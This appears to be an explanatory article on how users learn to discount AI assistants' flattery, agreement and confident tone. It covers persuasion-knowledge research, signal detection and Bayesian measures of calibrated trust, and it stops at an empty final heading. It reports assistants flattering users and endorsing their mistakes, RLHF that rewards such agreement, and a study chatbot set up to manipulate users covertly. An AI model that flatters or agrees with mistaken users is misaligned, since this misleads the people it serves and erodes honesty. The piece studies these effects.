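# How users learn to distrust AI assistants' rhetoric, and what that does to calibrated trust

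## Assistant rhetoric and the measurement of calibrated trust

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict text, then trained further to be useful in conversation. Their answers often share a recognisable style, praising the question, agreeing with the user, reassuring and sounding sure. *Assistant rhetoric* means the features of an assistant's wording that can sway a reader independently of the evidence in the answer.

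People who use assistants a lot may come to notice this rhetoric and trust the answer less because of it. Shoppers do something similar with salespeople, and consumer psychologists use the term "persuasion knowledge" for people's beliefs about such tactics and how to deal with them. It is hard to establish whether this learning makes people better at using assistants, because a user who rejects more wrong answers may also be rejecting more correct ones.

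### One answer in two versions

Suppose a user has some savings and a credit-card debt, and tells an assistant that paying off the card first seems best. A plain answer might run:

> I'd pay off the card first. It charges 22% a year and the savings account pays 4%, so every £100 you move from savings to the card leaves you about £18 better off after a year. I'd still keep enough in savings for an emergency.

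The same answer with rhetoric:

> Great question, and you're absolutely right! Paying off the card first is without a doubt the smartest move. It charges 22% a year and the savings account pays 4%, so every £100 you move from savings to the card leaves you about £18 better off after a year. Keep enough in savings for an emergency, and don't worry, you've got this. This isn't just paying off debt, it's taking back control.

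Both versions give the same figures and advice. The second adds praise ("great question"), agreement ("absolutely right"), certainty ("without a doubt"), reassurance ("don't worry") and a closing stock phrase of the form "this isn't just X, it's Y". These additions have no bearing on the arithmetic (22 minus 4 is 18), but any of them becomes a *style cue* once a reader treats it as evidence about the answer or its author.

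The agreement in the second version is deserved. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and the same opening would be sycophantic if the user had proposed letting the card debt grow. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurement on this distinction, counting agreement as a failure only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. A reader can therefore recognize "you're absolutely right" as rhetoric without yet knowing whether it is sycophancy.

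Users also tend to treat a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 25 people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose between relying on the reply and looking the answer up. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and looked the answer up about 90% of the time after a hedge. They relied on bare statements such as "The answer is (A)" as often as on the confident ones, so removing "without a doubt" from the credit-card answer probably wouldn't make it sound less sure. The usual level of hedging also differs between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 59% of the certainty markers in GPT-4o's Japanese output were hedges, while 80% of those in its Mandarin output were boosters.

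### Why training on ratings can produce it

Developers typically collect pairs of answers to the same request and ask people which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can magnify a small bias in the ratings. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved for an idealised version of the training that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exponentially weighted reward among the answers the model would give before the training. They then had reward models score replies to questions in which the user suggests a mistaken answer or challenges the model's own, comparing 64 replies that endorsed the error with 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the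 questions, the endorsing replies scored higher on average.

The strength of raters' preference for agreement is less certain than accounts usually suggest. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features of which answer people preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three collections of human choices to measure how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points among crowdworkers, 8.6 among visitors to a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 among annotators from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right, but it reached 23.4 points when users of the public site made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Some of the pressure towards flattery may also come from language models used as judges. In *Flattery, Fluff,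 and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be more flattering. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

The confident tone seems to have a slightly different origin. According to *Relying on the Unreliable*, raters mark down hedges but don't reward boosters such as "I'm sure". A reward model trained on such ratings gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Stock phrasings may be a side effect of comparing answers one pair at a time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase "rather than" appeared in computational-linguistics papers at seven times its 2019 rate. Raters and reward models both favour the construction. The team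 conjectures that a rater sees it in one answer, where it looks like careful thinking, and doesn't have to read it repeatedly.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

In everyday speech, "trust" covers both a feeling about an assistant and the act of following its answer. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on AI advice still uses, distinguishes them. Trust is an attitude. It is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which for an assistant means acting on its answer. The attitude shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow, so an operator short of time may leave a trusted tool switched off. Conversely, someone may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option.

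There is a wide gap between users' stated attitudes to AI and their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a questionnaire about relying on an AI system correlated at r = .425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. A survey in which users report having grown wary of assistants is therefore weak evidence about whether they rely on assistants' answers any less.

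Lee and See use *calibration* for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. Resolution and specificity also matter for a tool as broad as an assistant. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function and moment or to the system as a whole. A user with one overall level of trust could be right about an assistant on average while trusting its arithmetic too little and its citations too much. *Calibrated trust*, in the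 full sense, varies with the assistant's reliability on each task.

Being warier may not make a person better calibrated. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The result was unexpected and concerns automation much older than AI assistants, so it is weak evidence on its own. But Lee and See note similar findings about trust between people, where the more trusting are no more gullible than others.

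### Measuring reliance

*Overreliance* is acting on an answer that is wrong, and *underreliance* is failing to act on one that is right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, tighten both. If a user and an AI give the same wrong answer, the AI may have misled nobody, since the user would have got it wrong alone. Their procedure therefore has each participant answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell there whom the participant relied on. Two ratios describe the rest:

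$$\text{relative AI reliance (RAIR)} = \frac{\text{user was wrong, switches to correct advice}}{\text{user was wrong, advice was correct}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance (RSR)} = \frac{\text{user was right, resists wrong advice}}{\text{user was right, advice was wrong}}$$

A low RAIR means underreliance and a low RSR means overreliance. A user who always follows the advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who always ignores it has the reverse. Only a user who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both.

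Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had an RSR of about 72% and an RAIR of about 30%, which means that when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they failed to switch about 70% of the time. A second group also saw the words behind the verdict highlighted. Their RAIR was higher, at about 39%, and their RSR was slightly lower, at about 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain in RAIR is borderline (p = 0.05), but it fits the desired pattern, since participants accepted more good advice without clearly accepting more bad advice.

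These rates depend heavily on the setting. In the question-answering games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), each team played with two AIs. Teams failed to take up correct help (underreliance) only 3.9% of the time, and an AI talked them out of a correct answer 1.7% of the time. When one of the AIs confirmed a team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%. An AI can therefore do harm by agreeing with a mistaken user, even if it doesn't flatter them.

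RAIR and RSR require the user to give an initial answer before seeing the assistant's. A person who asks an assistant whether two medicines interact usually has no initial answer, and can only accept or reject the reply. Signal detection theory deals with this kind of choice.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the theory describes anyone making such a decision by two separate qualities: how well they can tell the two kinds of thing apart, and how inclined they are to give one verdict or the other. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, illustrate the second with Higham's own marking. When he moved from Canada, where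 the average undergraduate essay got about 70%, to Britain, where about 62% is typical, he had to lower the marks on his first batch. He thought no worse of the essays, but he now required better work for a given mark.

For a user checking an assistant, picture each answer as giving some impression of being wrong. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the user rejects whatever falls beyond a certain line. Let the hit rate H be the share of wrong answers the user rejects, and the false-alarm rate F the share of right answers the user rejects. Then

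$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.10) = −1.28. *Discernment*, d′, is the distance between the two groups of impressions, and it is zero for a user who rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. The *response threshold*, c, is the position of the line. It is positive for a user who is reluctant to reject answers and negative for one who rejects them readily. For convenience, the formulas assume that both groups follow bell curves of equal width, which won't hold exactly.

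Some studies, such as *Beyond AI advice* (2026), use the opposite convention and count accepting correct advice as a hit. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a "negative bias" in that paper means readiness to accept advice.

Rating scales can mislead even more. Higham and colleagues model people who rate items from 1 to 7 and compare the average rating of true items with that of false ones. With discernment held constant, the difference between the averages rises from about 1.0 to about 2.2 just because raters start using the ends of the scale. So users who rate good and bad answers further apart than before haven't necessarily become better judges. Higham and colleagues recommend measuring the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every threshold. That area barely changes when only the use of the scale changes.

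### A hundred answers

If a user sees 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and rejects 10 of the wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones, the hit rate (H) is 0.50 and the false-alarm rate (F) is 0.10. This gives d′ = 1.28 and c = 0.64. The user makes 18 mistakes by accepting 10 wrong answers and rejecting 8 right ones.

The user then becomes more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, the user rejects about 15.5 of the wrong answers (H = 0.775) and 24 of the right ones (F = 0.30). The table compares this user with one who catches just as many errors by becoming more discerning.

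| User | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | d′ | c | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 8 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 18 |
| More suspicious | 15.5 | 24 | 1.28 | −0.12 | 28.5 |
| More discerning | 15.5 | 8 | 2.04 | 0.26 | 12.5 |

The last two users would score the same in a study that counted only the errors they caught. But the suspicious one makes more mistakes than the 20 a user would make by accepting everything.

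The extra suspicion stops 5.5 errors but also rejects 16 more good answers, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about three times as much harm as a needless rejection (16 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 2.9). That is easily true for a question about medicines, where a needless rejection may mean spending a minute reading the leaflet. It probably isn't true for help with a birthday invitation. The break-even ratio also rises with the assistant's accuracy, so a level of suspicion that suits a poor assistant can be excessive with a good one. If half the answers were wrong, the same shift would be worthwhile even if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful. If only 5 in 100 were wrong, a missed error would have to do about 14 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

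Learning to distrust assistant rhetoric could affect a user's trust in three ways. Discernment may improve, raising d′, if the cues the user has learned do accompany wrong answers (the strength of that association is their cue validity). The user may instead acquire only *general suspicion*, where c falls and d′ does not change, as in the table's second row. Or the user may misplace trust when the cues disappear. Someone who has learned to treat praise and gushing certainty as signs of a bad answer may treat a sober tone as a sign of a good one, even though a developer can train an assistant to stop praising users without making its answers more accurate.

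## How people recognise a persuasion tactic

Before users can discount an assistant's praise, they have to see it as something other than a sincere opinion. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) is the best-known account of how people come to see sellers' remarks this way. Friestad and Wright objected that theories of persuasion had left out what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. According to Nielsen, Bellger and Siems, the model extends Wright's 1986 idea of a "schemer schema". In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) recount the work that has since built on the model.

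### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

In the model, the agent is the person doing the persuading and the target is the person being persuaded. The target draws on three bodies of knowledge. For someone buying a mattress, *topic knowledge* is what they know about mattresses, such as how foam compares with springs. *Agent knowledge* is what they know about the seller, such as how well informed the salesperson is and whether the shop pays commission. *Persuasion knowledge* is what they know about persuasion itself. The buyer may believe that a "today only" price is meant to hurry people, that hurried people compare less, that this is a bit unfair, and that the way to deal with it is to go home and think.

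According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, people rely more on persuasion knowledge, their understanding of persuasion tactics, when they know little about the topic. A buyer who can't judge a product's quality can still recognise "today only" as a sales tactic. Many people ask an assistant a question because they know little about the topic. If the same pattern holds for AI assistants, these users are the most inclined to judge an answer by its style.

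People pick up persuasion knowledge by dealing with persuaders, by watching others deal with them, and from the culture around them. Adults have more of it than children, and they keep learning as sellers come up with new tactics. Working in sales may teach people things that shopping doesn't. Main, Guo and White (2019), in *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings*, had a man offer chocolate samples to 84 passers-by at a business school. He told some that he was a consultant for the chocolate company and others that he was a student research assistant. People who had worked in sales stayed with him for an average of 3.69 minutes when he was a student and 2.83 minutes when he was a consultant. People without sales experience stayed about 3.1 minutes either way. That falls between the other group's two averages, which looks more like indifference to the man's role than the defensiveness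 towards everyone that Main and colleagues had expected. The study is small, and people who take sales jobs may already differ from others.

Friestad and Wright call it a *change of meaning* when someone starts to see an action as a tactic. The action stays the same, but the person responds to it differently. Xing gives the example of posts by online influencers, which followers took for recommendations from a friend until they learned about sponsorship. The new meaning can persist. A shopper who has understood the purpose of a "today only" sign will probably read the next one the same way.

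People can recognise a tactic without resisting it. Targets in the model have their own goals, such as forming an accurate view of the product or deciding whether to deal with the seller again. They may even admire a skilful pitch.

The model also implies that persuasion tactics change over time, because their targets learn. Consumers are "moving targets". A tactic becomes less effective as people get to know it, so agents who want to keep selling have to find another. Xing illustrates this with marketing emails. Once people had learned to ignore plain promotions, marketers tried misleading subject lines. When people saw through those too, marketers turned to articles that offered something useful.

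An assistant's rhetoric might adapt in this way without a marketer. If the people who rate answers grow tired of "great question", a reward model trained on their choices will probably score it lower, and the next version of the assistant will use it less. Training will continue to reward any flattery that the raters haven't noticed. This is an inference from how the training works, but it suggests that users may be learning to spot rhetoric that is already becoming less common.

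### One compliment, step by step

Suppose a customer is standing in front of a shop mirror in a jacket.

1. The clerk says, "That really suits you." The customer forms a first impression without effort: the clerk seems friendly, and the jacket probably does look good.
2. The customer wonders why the clerk said it. The clerk earns commission and the customer hasn't paid yet, so a compliment now could help to make the sale.
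3. The remark changes meaning. The customer had taken it as an opinion about the jacket and now takes it as part of selling the jacket. It also becomes much less informative, since the clerk might have said the same about any jacket in the shop.
4. The customer responds, perhaps by asking a friend, checking the returns policy, thinking less of the clerk, or buying the jacket anyway because it fits.

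In many exchanges, the customer never gets past a first impression. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that whether a customer goes further depends on how readily an ulterior motive comes to mind (accessibility) and how much attention the customer has to spare (cognitive capacity). Xing explains in *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* that the first impression is automatic, whereas correcting it for a possible motive takes effort.

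Campbell and Kirmani tested how people judge a salesperson who flatters a customer. The flattery came either before the purchase, when the motive is obvious, or afterwards, when there is no longer a sale to win. Some participants were the targets, busy with the exchange, while others only observed. When the flattery came before the purchase, both targets and observers found the salesperson less sincere. When it came afterwards, the busy targets were less likely than the observers to suspect a motive.

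Campbell and Kirmani attribute this to mental load rather than vanity. They found that busy targets became more suspicious if something unrelated to the sale had already made them think about ulterior motives. Reminding people of persuasion tactics in general didn't have this effect. A person can apparently know that salespeople use compliments and still draw no conclusion from one until they think about the salesperson's motive.

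Other experiments suggest that shoppers distrust flattery even when the clerk has less of a motive than this. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2004), people who read about flattery after a purchase reacted more negatively than Main thought the situation warranted. Customers in a real shop responded mainly to whether they were flattered, and hardly to whether it happened before or after the purchase. Main calls this the sinister attribution error. UBC News describes a similar experiment in which 102 students bought sunglasses. Some clerks told students after the purchase that the glasses looked good, and the students didn't trust those clerks either.

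The two sets of findings are compatible, because Campbell and Kirmani's busy targets were less suspicious than the observers but not necessarily free of suspicion. Suspicion after a purchase is also not clearly an error, because a clerk who flatters a customer at the till may be hoping that the customer will come back.

### Ambiguous remarks and vigilant readers

Wording can also bring a motive to mind. Campbell showed in 1995 that some devices for catching attention in advertisements can backfire, such as withholding the sponsor's name until late in the advertisement or drawing the eye with something that has little to do with the product. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* (Kirmani and Zhu, 2007) summarises this line of work as showing that such devices lead people to infer manipulative intent and then think less of the brand. Everyone expects an advertisement to persuade, but manipulative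 intent is a more serious charge because the reader concludes that the advertiser is using unfair or inappropriate means.

Plenty of wording can be read as either innocent or a persuasion tactic. Kirmani and Zhu showed 129 students an advertisement for a digital camera called Calan. It cited a study in which consumers had preferred Calan's pictures. In the most straightforward version, the magazine *Consumer Reports* had run the study and compared Calan with named brands such as Canon and Kodak. An ambiguous version kept *Consumer Reports* but compared Calan only with "the leading brand", which might be innocent shorthand or a way to hide a mediocre rival. In the most suspect version, Calan's own maker had run the study and the rival was again "the leading brand".

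Before seeing the advertisement, half the students listed their hopes and the other half listed their duties. Listing duties tends to put people on their guard. The two groups gave the brand similar ratings after the straightforward version and similarly low ratings after the most suspect one. After the ambiguous version, the students who had listed hopes rated the brand 4.41 out of 7, while those who had listed duties rated it 3.23. The guarded students didn't report being more involved or write down significantly more thoughts, so they seem to have read the same words with a different expectation. Each version had only about 20 readers per group, and the result only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, it fits the idea that vigilant readers are more likely than relaxed ones to see a message as a tactic rather than as information.

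### Influence that doesn't look like persuasion

Some influence works because people don't see it as persuasion. Asking people whether they intend to do something can change whether they do it, an effect psychologists call mere measurement. The question tends to encourage behaviour people approve of and discourage behaviour they don't. In *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) argued that the effect occurs because the question looks harmless.

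In one study, researchers asked students how likely they were to floss their teeth in the next week, and a week later asked how often they had done so. Students who had been asked the first question with no sponsor named reported flossing 10.00 times, compared with 6.41 times for students who hadn't been asked it. The figure was 8.30 when a small tag attributed the question to the American Dental Association, and 1.75 when the tag named an invented Association of Dental Products Manufacturers. The question was the same each time, but the manufacturers' tag suggested a motive for asking it. In a separate test, people rated the persuasive intent of such questions at 2.43 out of 7 when no sponsor was named and 5.89 when the sponsor had something to gain.

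Williams and colleagues then had some students count their own blinks while reading and answering the question. The table shows the results for flossing and, from a further experiment, the share of students who chose cookies over rice cakes after a question about eating fatty foods.

| Question put to the student | Times flossed, full attention | Times flossed, counting blinks | Chose cookies, full attention | Chose cookies, counting blinks |
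|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about the behaviour | 2.66 | 2.70 | 82.6% | 73.9% |
| Question alone | 5.27 | 6.25 | 37.0% | 44.1% |
| Question from a self-interested sponsor | 1.92 | 4.94 | 78.3% | 39.5% |

When students were paying full attention, naming a self-interested sponsor cancelled the question's effect. Students who were counting blinks behaved much as if there had been no sponsor. They seem to have read the sponsor's name but not treated it as a reason for suspicion. In a small test with 28 people, 79% of those counting blinks could pick the name out of a list afterwards, compared with 86% of the others.

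In a last experiment, Williams and colleagues deliberately produced a change of meaning by having some students read a summary of research on mere measurement before asking them whether they would join Teach for America, a volunteer teaching programme. Only 5 of these 38 students then requested more information about the programme, compared with 12 of 35 who had answered the question without the explanation and 4 of 35 who had never been asked. Students who had read the summary also rated the question as far more persuasive in intent (5.24 out of 7, against 1.77). Campbell and Kirmani found that reminders of tactics had no effect, but this summary explained what a particular question could do to the reader, and the ratings show that readers inferred an intention from it.

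The sizes of these effects deserve less confidence than their pattern. One line on a questionnaire reportedly halved the number of students who ate a cookie, which is a large effect. Students who weren't asked about flossing reported doing it 6.41 times a week in one experiment and 2.66 times in the next, so the self-reports are noisy. The Teach for America result rests on about eight people, and anyone who had just read about the effect could have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The pattern is more believable because Campbell and Kirmani, who used a different kind of influence, also found that people miss a motive when they are busy.

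### What motive can a user ascribe to an assistant?

The customer in the jacket could explain the clerk's compliment by the commission. The second step, inferring a motive, is harder for the user who proposes paying off a credit card and hears "you're absolutely right!" from an assistant, because the assistant earns no commission.

The user might consider that the company that makes the assistant has a commercial interest in people coming back, and that pleasant answers may help with that. That interest is real but remote, since nothing is for sale in an answer about credit-card debt. This resembles flattery at the till after the customer has paid, when Campbell and Kirmani's busy targets were slow to suspect anything. An assistant that earned a fee on the loans it recommended would be much closer to the clerk on commission.

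A better-informed user might think of the training, which can reward agreeable answers. That explains the agreement even if nobody at the company decided to flatter users. Training is more a cause than a motive, and people's experience as shoppers doesn't teach them to look for it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that users find it especially hard to trace influence to a source when it arises from training and system design.

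A third possibility is that a business has built its own service on an assistant and secretly instructed it to steer customers. The motive is an ordinary seller's, but the user can't see the seller. Many users may ascribe no motive at all and take "great question" as routine politeness, like "have a nice day".

The choice matters because people use a motive to judge which way to correct. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a maker of dental products wants more flossing and a fruit growers' association wants people to eat less fat, so a suspicious student knows which way each question is pushing. A shopper likewise knows that a clerk on commission wants a sale. But knowing that a company wants people to keep using its assistant doesn't reveal whether the assistant would favour the credit card or the savings account. The user can work out a direction only by reasoning that a system built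 to please will lean towards whatever the user already seems to think. That inference would be useful, since it identifies agreement as the part to check, but it is harder to make than the one about the clerk.

None of the experiments on shoppers and students involved an AI, so applying their conditions to assistants is inference. Smith and colleagues provide a little direct evidence. While designing an interface that labels manipulative tactics, they interviewed 12 people who had just talked with a chatbot that was secretly pursuing its own goal. One said the chatbot had seemed to be "trying to push me, but I didn't know how" until the labels named what it was doing. Others had noticed the manipulation without help, because this early version was often so blatant. People can evidently recognise a persuasive motive in a machine when it is obvious enough. But the interviewees came from the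 researchers' own networks, and the chatbot had been set up to manipulate. An ordinary assistant that says "you're absolutely right" gives users much less evidence of a motive.

Users probably also have little attention to spare, because they usually open an assistant to get something done, and reading the answer is part of the task. Smith and colleagues' interviewees rarely used a side panel listing the tactics found so far, and often preferred to get on with the conversation. But users have one advantage over shoppers, because the reply stays on the screen and no clerk is waiting. They can reread it later with an observer's detachment, though they may not.

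The largest obstacle to recognising an assistant's flattery as a tactic may be that it comes mixed with help. A good shop clerk is helpful too, but customers generally know that the clerk's job is to sell. An assistant may have given the same user hundreds of useful answers, which builds up favourable agent knowledge, and it puts praise in the same paragraph as useful information. The praise may also be deserved, which makes "You're absolutely right" an ambiguous cue like "the leading brand". Kirmani and Zhu's result suggests that guarded users would see it as a tactic, while relaxed users would take it as confirmation. If so, the same person might notice the tactic when asking about a medicine but miss it when asking about a business idea that excites them. This is a prediction to test, since the study's participants weren't talking to an assistant.

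Some conditions make an assistant's persuasion tactics easier to recognise. Main's shoppers distrusted flattery even when there was no sale left to make, which suggests that people can learn to suspect a whole class of speakers without working out a motive each time. Users may come to see assistants as flatterers in the same way. An assistant also repeats itself far more than any salesperson a customer is likely to meet. A user who asks a careless question and is told it was a great one learns that the phrase is unreliable as praise, whatever they believe about the company behind the assistant.

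People can learn to ignore an uninformative signal without suspecting a motive behind it, as they would with a thermometer that always reads 20 degrees. A user who treats an assistant's praise as a verbal tic can skip it and judge the rest of the answer as before, but one who sees the praise as an attempt to win them over has reason to question the rest too.

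## What people discount after recognising a tactic

A user who recognises an assistant's praise as a tactic still has to decide what to believe less because of it. Suppose a charity worker pastes a draft grant application into an assistant and reads, "This is a wonderful draft! The budget lines add up to £9,400, though, and you've written £9,600." The charity worker might ignore "wonderful" and correct the total, which discounts only the cue. A more suspicious reader might doubt the sum because it came with flattery, which discounts the message. The praise might also put someone off this assistant, which discounts the source, or off AI in general, which discounts every source of its kind.

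These reactions need different amounts of evidence to justify them, and ignoring the praise needs the least.

### What praise is worth as evidence

Say the assistant praises 95% of good drafts and 90% of poor ones, and the charity worker starts out thinking the draft is as likely to be good as poor. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the *likelihood ratio*. This is how often the evidence turns up when the belief is true, divided by how often it turns up when the belief is false:

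$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{praise})}{P(\text{poor}\mid\text{praise})}=\frac{P(\text{praise}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{praise}\mid\text{poor})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{poor})}=\frac{0.95}{0.90}\times\frac{0.50}{0.50}\approx 1.06$$

Odds of 1.06 to 1 correspond to a probability of 51.4%, so the praise should raise the charity worker's belief that the draft is good by 1.4 percentage points. In practice, they can ignore it. Praise from a blunt colleague who praises 80% of good drafts and 20% of poor ones has a likelihood ratio of 4, so "wonderful" from that colleague should raise the belief from 50% to 80%.

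Users like the charity worker can tell that the assistant's praise is nearly worthless from how often it comes, without knowing how often it praises good and poor drafts separately. If half of all drafts are good, this assistant praises 92.5% of drafts overall. Even if it praised every good draft, only 54% of the drafts it praised would be good (50 ÷ 92.5). Missing praise is more informative. The assistant withholds praise from 5% of good drafts and 10% of poor ones, so a draft without praise has only a 33% chance of being good.

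Counting an assistant's praise against a draft, rather than just ignoring it, would make sense only if the assistant praised poor drafts more often than good ones. That is conceivable if it tries to encourage struggling writers.

Users need a further reason to doubt the budget total, because nothing so far connects praise with arithmetic mistakes. Suppose 90% of the assistant's corrections of this kind are right. If it praises equally often whether a correction is right or wrong, a correction that comes with praise is still 90% likely to be right. Even if it praised 90% of the time when wrong and 60% when right, that likelihood would fall only to about 86%.

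The charity worker arguably has less reason than usual to doubt this claim, because an assistant built to please would be more likely to miss an error than to invent one.

A compliment can also be evidence about the speaker. Suppose a candid clerk compliments half the jackets customers try on, and a pushy clerk compliments 95% of them. A customer who thinks the two kinds of clerk are equally likely should be 66% sure the clerk is pushy after one compliment, and 87% sure after compliments on three different jackets. The compliments are evidence about the clerk's honesty, but they give the customer little reason to doubt the clerk's knowledge of fabrics. To disbelieve the clerk's claim that the lining is silk, the customer also has to think that pushy clerks misstate facts.

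Regular users of an assistant already know that it praises nearly everything. They learn nothing new about it from the fortieth "great question", so a user who trusts it a little less each time is counting the same evidence repeatedly.

### Suspicion of the clerk

Shoppers seem to discount more than the compliment itself. *Christmas Clerks Beware* (Chan, 2006) describes a sunglasses experiment with 102 students, which Main, Dahl and Darke published in 2007. Clerks at a kiosk in a student union building used a fixed script that included "I think they look good on you. They really suit you." Some customers heard this before paying and some afterwards, while a control group chatted with the clerk but received no compliments. Customers then filled in a questionnaire about whether and when the clerk had flattered them, and how trustworthy the clerk seemed.

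The flattered customers reacted negatively to the clerk, even after paying. They were holding the praise against the clerk, because if they had merely ignored it, they would have rated the flattering clerk much like the chatty one.

They may have been right to, since a clerk who compliments everyone after the sale probably does so before it too. If the customers were typical, they also had little trust in salespeople to begin with. Chan cites a 2003 survey in which only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, about the same as national politicians (9%) and well below car mechanics (33%).

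The experiment also can't show whether distrust of the clerk extended to anything else the clerk might say, because participants answered questions only about the clerk. A customer could find the clerk insincere and still believe that the lenses block ultraviolet light.

In a further field experiment by Main, customers responded only slightly more positively to flattery when a negative evaluation preceded it. Some criticism might have been expected to restore the value of praise, since a speaker who sometimes criticises is more like the blunt colleague. An assistant that opens with one small criticism before its usual praise may gain just as little. That seems reasonable, because a single criticism is weak evidence of candour and a practised seller could also use it as a tactic.

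Some of the distrust may fall on the person who accepts the flattery. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) suggests that leaders risk looking naive when others see them rewarding flatterers. Someone who tells a meeting that the assistant called the plan brilliant may run a similar risk.

### From one advertiser to all advertising

Distrust spreads much further when people find out that an advertisement has misled them. In *The Defensive Consumer* (2007), Darke and Ritchie describe complaints to a Canadian regulator about a photo shop that advertised a well-known brand of paper but printed on a cheaper one, and a computer shop that offered a discount on printers without mentioning that they were refurbished. In a series of studies, they found that deceived consumers became more negative about later advertisements from the same advertiser, and also about those from other advertisers,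 in other regions, with other kinds of products and claims.

Darke and Ritchie call the process defensive stereotyping. The deception reminds people of their existing beliefs about advertising and marketing in general, and those beliefs make the next advertisement less credible. The distrust also hurt advertisers with superior products. Ray (2007), in *Suspicious minds*, reports that the effect was still present 24 hours later. That is long for a laboratory effect, but much shorter than the months or years over which people use an assistant.

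Some spread of distrust is reasonable, since one deceptive advertisement is evidence about how honest advertisers are. But it shouldn't change an experienced shopper's view much. If someone has checked 200 advertisements and found 20 of them misleading, one more bad one raises the rate from 10% to 10.4%. Most people have checked far fewer, so they fall back on a stereotype, which the deception brings to mind.

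Distrust may spread even without an outright lie. Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010) found in *Great expectations and broken promises* that when a product falls short of what people expected, the resulting distrust can carry over to unrelated products and companies.

For an assistant, the closest equivalent to these deceptions is an invented reference that the user tries to look up. A user who notices that the assistant says "great question" to everyone hasn't caught it in a false claim, so Darke and Ritchie's results don't imply that the user would doubt everything else it says. Sycophancy can combine a tactic with a false claim, and a user who acts on "you're absolutely right" and later finds out that they were wrong has noticed both.

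Sponsorship labels on posts and videos provide a broader test, because they reveal a motive without exposing a lie. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers. On average, disclosure lowered people's attitudes to the brand, the credibility of the content and their opinion of the source, and it increased their resistance, so the discount wasn't confined to one target. But a sponsor's money gives a motive for the whole post, including its factual claims, so readers have a reason to doubt more of it. These findings would therefore apply more directly to an assistant whose answers companies had paid for than to one that is merely effusive.

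People may discount less after recognising a tactic if they already trust its source. Some radio and television advertisements end with a disclaimer read very fast, which can sound like an attempt to hide something. Herbst, Finkel and colleagues (2012) argue that this puts people off brands they distrust or don't know, but not brands they trust. This fits Bayes' rule, since it takes strong evidence to shift a strong starting belief. If assistants benefit in the same way, users who have had hundreds of useful answers from one would be less likely to distrust it needlessly over a few compliments, but also less likely to distrust it when they should.

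### Flattery that works after people dismiss it

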